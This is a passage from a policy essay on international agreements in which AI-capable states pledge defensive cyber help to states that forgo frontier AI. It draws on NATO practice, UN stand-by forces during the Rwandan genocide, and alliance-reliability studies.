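The trigger depends on harm because nobody could prove within hours that a model had written the malware. It is also much lower than the trigger for Article 5. A low trigger suits repairs and warnings, which no other state could reasonably object to. It is harder to justify for strikes, because governments disagree about whether a state may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Each pledging state would have to apply its own view of the law, as NATO's members do.

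> 3. Each pledging state deposits a list of the kinds of help it is prepared to give and how quickly it can give each one. Warnings, repairs and searches for flaws begin on the day the limits take effect. Other help follows on request.

A schedule would let the restraining state know more about the help it could expect than NATO's planners know about an ally's cyber effects, without exposing any tool. For example, an entry could promise "help in removing intruders from hospital networks, starting within two days" without describing the model that would do the work. The pledge's second sentence differs most from SCEPVA, because it would have some of the help provided now instead of in the future.

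> 4. The pledging state alone decides whether to grant a request. It answers within 24 hours and explains any refusal to the requesting state. It commands its own operators and models and may limit or stop its help at any time. Only the requesting state may authorise action on its own networks.

This keeps SCEPVA's national control but adds a deadline for answering. NATO has published no such deadline. A quick refusal helps a state under attack, which can then ask someone else or shut its systems down. If a company owns the models, the government would also need a contract or legal power that lets it fulfill its pledge, and it should have to show proof of this when it deposits its schedule.

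> 5. The pledging state need not disclose its models, methods or sources. It discloses the intended effect, the timing and any known risk to the requesting state's systems. It reports every flaw it finds in those systems and does not use its access for espionage.

The first two sentences match SCEPVA. NATO needs the third less, because an ally that disables an enemy's radar never enters the commander's own network. A state that lets a foreign model search its ministries' software takes a bigger risk. The promise to report every flaw would be hard to verify, but a state caught breaking it would have breached a written agreement, with consequences that an unwritten understanding would not carry.

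> 6. The limits and the pledges run for the same fixed period. If every pledging state refuses or ignores a valid request, the requesting state may suspend the limits on four months' notice. A state must give twelve months' notice to withdraw its pledge.

SCEPVA has no equivalent, and needs none, because a NATO member gives up nothing to request a cyber effect. The four months come from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, in which Finke (2026) studied how states might leave an agreement that limits the computing power used in training. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits, with a right to withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances.

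A restraining state would be unwise to leave this clause out and rely on general treaty law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, and parties that expressly permit refusal have foreseen it. A refusal by the pledging state would not be a breach either, since clause 4 allows it.

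Somebody would still have to decide whether a request was valid. Otherwise a state that wanted to resume development could stage a minor emergency, ask for impossible help and withdraw from the agreement when nobody provided it. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate, which shows that such disputes can last for decades without bringing the state back into the agreement.

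### Paying now for help later

The main objection to any pledge of this kind is that the restraining state makes its sacrifices immediately. It stops training advanced models, its researchers move abroad or change fields, and its companies fall behind. The pledging state takes on a burden only if it grants a request, perhaps years later, and it can reassess that burden before deciding.

The bargain may also get worse with time. Patell and Guest describe two ways a promise can weaken. In a "power shift", a state makes a promise while it still needs other countries' goodwill, then grows so strong that the goodwill matters much less. In a "type shift", what the state wants changes, for instance because voters elect a new government. They were writing about promises not to attack, but a promise to help is probably more exposed to both problems, because defending another country takes scarce experts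 and may provoke its attacker, while leaving it alone can require no resources.

Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply with limits on AI if no technical system can enforce them. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation would be enough once a state had an overwhelming advantage, although they think losing it would still do that state some harm. On either view, a small country would be relying on the pledging state to keep caring about its reputation.

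NATO members have other protection if an ally declines a request for a cyber effect, such as shutting down a radar network. Article 5 still obliges that ally to assist a member under armed attack in some way. The member that asked also has a seat on the Council, its own armed forces and, in many cases, allied troops on its soil. A state that forgoes frontier AI and belongs to no alliance may have only the pledge to rely on. The objection is much weaker for an existing ally of the pledging state, such as a NATO member that agreed to forgo frontier AI.

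The usual objection to a binding pledge is that few governments would sign one, and the history of UN peacekeeping supports this. In the early 1990s the UN wanted troops it could deploy quickly. According to the UN Joint Inspection Unit (1995), the Netherlands proposed a permanent UN brigade of individually recruited soldiers, at an initial cost of $250 million to $300 million a year, but treated it as a long-term objective. The United States said in 1994 that it would not support a standing UN army or even earmark particular units, though it would supply information about its capabilities.

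Governments were more willing to join "stand-by arrangements", under which national units stayed at home and each government kept the final decision. By May 1995, two countries had signed memoranda and another 39 had officially said they were willing to take part. Offers totalled about 72,000 personnel. The memoranda listed resources, response times and conditions, much as the schedule in clause 3 would.

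### Stand-by forces and the Rwandan genocide

The stand-by system had already failed a severe test. In April 1994 extremists in Rwanda began murdering members of the Tutsi minority and moderate Hutus, and they killed about 800,000 people in roughly 100 days, according to a later UN inquiry. The Security Council cut the UN mission there to 270 people, then on 17 May authorised an expansion to 5,500. Nineteen governments had by then undertaken to keep troops on stand-by, but the Joint Inspection Unit records that none of them agreed to contribute.

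Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali described the search for troops in his *Letter dated 19 June 1994 from the Secretary-General* (1994). A month after the Council's decision, the mission had 503 people, about 9 percent of the authorised number, and 354 of them were ordinary troops. UN officials had approached more than 50 countries. Nine African governments had offered a battalion or a company, but eight of the offers depended on someone else supplying equipment. Italy and the Netherlands each offered an aircraft on condition that it stayed out of Rwandan airspace. No government able to send fully trained and equipped units had offered any. Boutros-Ghali warned that the mission might need about three more months before it could do its job.

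If each of the 19 stand-by governments had decided independently, with an even chance of agreeing, the odds against 19 refusals would have been more than 500,000 to 1. Even with only a one in ten chance of each agreeing, all 19 would have refused about 14 percent of the time. So the governments were very unwilling from the start, had the same reasons to stay away, or both. This matters for a restraining state that hopes to make itself safer by collecting several pledges.

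Laegreid's study of the Rwanda mission credits the stand-by roster with giving UN officials a clearer overview of the troops that might be available, but the roster did not commit anyone to send them. A schedule of AI help could fail in the same way, because a small country could have an accurate list of the help that might be available and still receive none of it.

The comparison has limits. Soldiers sent to Rwanda could have died there, while an operator repairing a hospital network from another continent is in little physical danger. A government that refused in 1994 lost nothing it had bargained for, whereas under clause 6 an AI-capable state that refused could lose the other side's restraint. On the other hand, no powerful protector of Rwanda threatened to retaliate against anyone who intervened, but an attacker with frontier AI might well do so.

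### How often allies keep their word

Defence treaties are firmer than stand-by arrangements, but estimates of how often states honour them vary widely. In *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Storm (2023) cites two early studies that found states honoured alliances in only 27 and 23 percent of cases.

In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell looked at what each treaty required. Many alliances apply only against a named enemy or in a particular region, and some oblige members only to consult or stay neutral. After allowing for these limits, they found that alliances were reliable 74.5 percent of the time. Storm notes that their data covered 1816 to the end of the Second World War. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) also reports a rate of about 75 percent.

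Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003 and got a much lower figure. Storm reports that they found states fulfilled 50 percent of all alliance commitments and 41.18 percent of defence pacts. Storm also cites a rate of 13.95 percent for defence pacts, which seems to describe the years from 1945, since it equals 6 of the 43 cases in that period. The earlier period has 59 cases, so if that reading is right, states honoured 42 of 102 defence commitments overall, and the rate fell from about 61 percent before 1945 to 14 percent afterwards.

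Storm gives good reasons to doubt that a restraining state should expect to be abandoned six times out of seven. The data include only wars between states, so they leave out NATO's response to the attacks of September 2001. They also leave out alliances that deterred every attack. Only 19 percent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were tested in this way, compared with 53 percent in the earlier period, and the weaker ones were probably more likely to be tested. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* uses updated data and estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in war over two centuries. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in multilateral alliances, but traces the multilateral result to a few closely related cases.

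The definition of help is a bigger problem here. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a defence pact as honoured only if the ally joins the war, which means contributing at least 1,000 troops or suffering at least 100 battle deaths. Arms, bases and intelligence do not count, and neither would anything in the six clauses. An AI-capable state could repair every power station in the country, expel the intruders and disable the attacker's servers, and still be counted as having broken its promise.

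The method of Leeds and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it compares conduct with the treaty's wording, and clause 4 permits refusal. A pledging state that refused every request within 24 hours, with reasons, would score 100 percent. No historical rate can therefore be used as the probability that help would arrive. The studies do suggest that states keep narrow promises more often than they appear to keep sweeping ones, which favours a short list of specific tasks over a general promise of protection.

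IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* found that strategic circumstances and opportunities to renege explained allies' reliability better than democracy or shared values did. A state that forgoes frontier AI should therefore prefer a helper with its own reasons to oppose the likely attacker, even over a friendlier government that has none. The finding also points to a weakness in the draft, because a right to refuse gives the helper about as much opportunity to renege as a treaty can.

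### What the pledge might be worth

A pledge is worth less to a restraining state the more likely the helper is to refuse. The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose the state faces a 0.2 probability of a serious attack during the agreement, and the attack would cause a loss of 100 units. Its expected loss is 20 units. If help would prevent 60 percent of the damage, a pledge certain to be honoured would be worth 12 units, and one with a 0.5 probability of being honoured would be worth 6.

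The state loses a net 8 units by forgoing frontier AI. This is the value of the growth and the means of self-defence it gives up, minus whatever it gains from a slower AI race.

| Pledge | Chance that help arrives | Expected loss avoided | Left after the cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pledge, honoured with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | −2 |
| One pledge, honoured with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 10.8 | +2.8 |
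| Three independent pledges at 0.5, where one helper is enough | 0.875 | 10.5 | +2.5 |
| Three pledges at 0.5, where all accept or all refuse together | 0.5 | 6 | −2 |

The pledge makes up for what a state loses by forgoing frontier AI only if the chance of receiving help is at least two-thirds, which is the share of alliances that *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* counts as fulfilled. At the 74.5 percent that Leeds and colleagues found, the pledge would be worth 8.9 and the state would come out slightly ahead. At Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's 41.18 percent, it would be worth 4.9. These estimates differ enough to change whether the state gains or loses, and wars between armies may not be a good guide to cyber attacks.

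A shortfall of 2 would not necessarily make the agreement fail, because the agreement could offer more than the pledge. Access to chips, as in the Secure Chips Agreement, might make up the difference.

The calculation leaves out deterrence, which could matter more than any factor it includes. An attacker that expects the victim to receive help may not attack at all. If the pledge honoured half the time also lowered the probability of attack from 0.2 to 0.17, the expected loss would fall from 20 to 11.9 and the pledge would be worth 8.1, enough to cover the cost. But a public refusal to help could encourage attacks, because it might show every potential attacker that the state was on its own, and by then the state would have no frontier AI to defend itself with.

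### Several helpers, and practice with them

In the table, three pledges look almost as good as one very reliable pledge, provided that the helpers decide independently. They probably would not, because they might all fear the same attacker, depend on the same company's models or wait to see what Washington did. If there were a 44 percent chance that they decided independently, and otherwise they all accepted or refused together, the three pledges would just cover the cost of 8.

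Each helper might also hold back because it expects another to act. If that lowered each one's probability of acting from 0.5 to 0.3, three independent pledges would be worth about 7.9, slightly less than what the state loses by restraint. The agreement could reduce this danger by naming one state as the first to respond and the others as reserves. The state forgoing frontier AI could also choose helpers with different AI suppliers and different quarrels. But each additional helper with access to its networks is another government that might spy on it.

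After Rwanda, the UN considered joint exercises as part of the remedy. Boutros-Ghali proposed a strategic reserve of national units that would stay in their home countries but train to common standards, use the same equipment and procedures, and exercise together regularly, as the Congressional Research Service's *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force?* describes. For AI help, an exercise could reveal that the helper's model cannot read the power company's logs, or that nobody in the health ministry has authority to let it in. If fixing such problems meant that help prevented 80 percent of the damage in the example instead of 60, even the pledge honoured half the time would be worth 8.

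Exercises would do less to resolve doubts about whether a government would decide to help. Ministers rarely take part, and a government can perform well in an exercise and still refuse in a crisis. An exercise that included the real approval process would at least show how long approval takes, and perhaps which ministry is likely to object.

Leppo's dissertation on alliance design, *Crafting Commitment*, examines how states use precise terms and joint institutions to manage the fear that an ally will abandon them. The schedules and the 24-hour deadline make the pledge somewhat more precise. A permanent joint office, where the helper's engineers worked alongside the restraining state's, would be a modest joint institution. It would also make refusing help more awkward, because the engineers would have to turn away people they had worked with for years.

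### Help that is already in place

The most direct remedy for the timing objection is to deliver part of the help at the start. A repaired flaw stays repaired even if relations worsen, and a foreign government cannot withhold during an attack help that it has already given. Suppose that half of the protection in the example, 30 of the 60 percentage points, came from work done beforehand. That half would be worth 6 for certain. The other half, which would still be refused half the time, would add 3, for a total of 9.

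This help would need constant renewal, because software changes and attackers' models improve. The pledging state could stop renewing it, but the state forgoing frontier AI would notice missed monthly repairs long before it noticed a broken promise about a hypothetical war. That state could then prepare, find another helper or start the process of leaving.

Patell and Guest discuss a similar case, in which a state builds a nuclear base in a country it has promised to defend. The state can't recover the construction cost, and it keeps paying for maintenance. They are sceptical that such spending proves good intentions when deceit would bring a large gain, and the same doubt applies here. An AI-capable state that mainly wanted a competitor out of the race might willingly pay for some repairs while planning to refuse anything riskier, although the repairs would still protect the hospitals.

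Money or equipment held as security could discourage a helper from refusing. In one version that Patell and Guest consider, the United States would house many of its AI chips in a country where it had little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. If a pledge of help worked this way, the helper would keep national control because it could still refuse, but it would lose its chips if it did. The host should not be the restraining state, because that state would then hold hardware it had promised not to use for frontier training. Patell and Guest also warn that a sum large enough to matter today could become trivial to a state that powerful AI had made far richer.

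### The right to start again

Under Clause 6, a refusal to help could release the victim from its limits on frontier AI. Other countries that value those limits therefore have reason to press a reluctant helper. But an enemy of the agreement could exploit the clause by attacking a state that has forgone frontier AI and whose protectors seem likely to refuse.

The right would help many states less than it appears to. Finke chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about that long, but the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A country that had stayed out of frontier AI for years would also need chips, electricity and experienced staff, and the states controlling the chip supply might be the ones that had just refused to help. The right would be most useful to countries close to the frontier, which need protection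 least.

Letting the state resume in steps would be more useful. It might gain the right to buy more chips for running existing models in its own defence on the day a request failed, and the right to train new models only after the four months. The limits could also let it keep a trained security team and run published models on its own computers from the beginning. That would give it some defence in the meantime, but as the team and computers became more capable, other signatories would find it harder to tell whether the state was still restraining itself.
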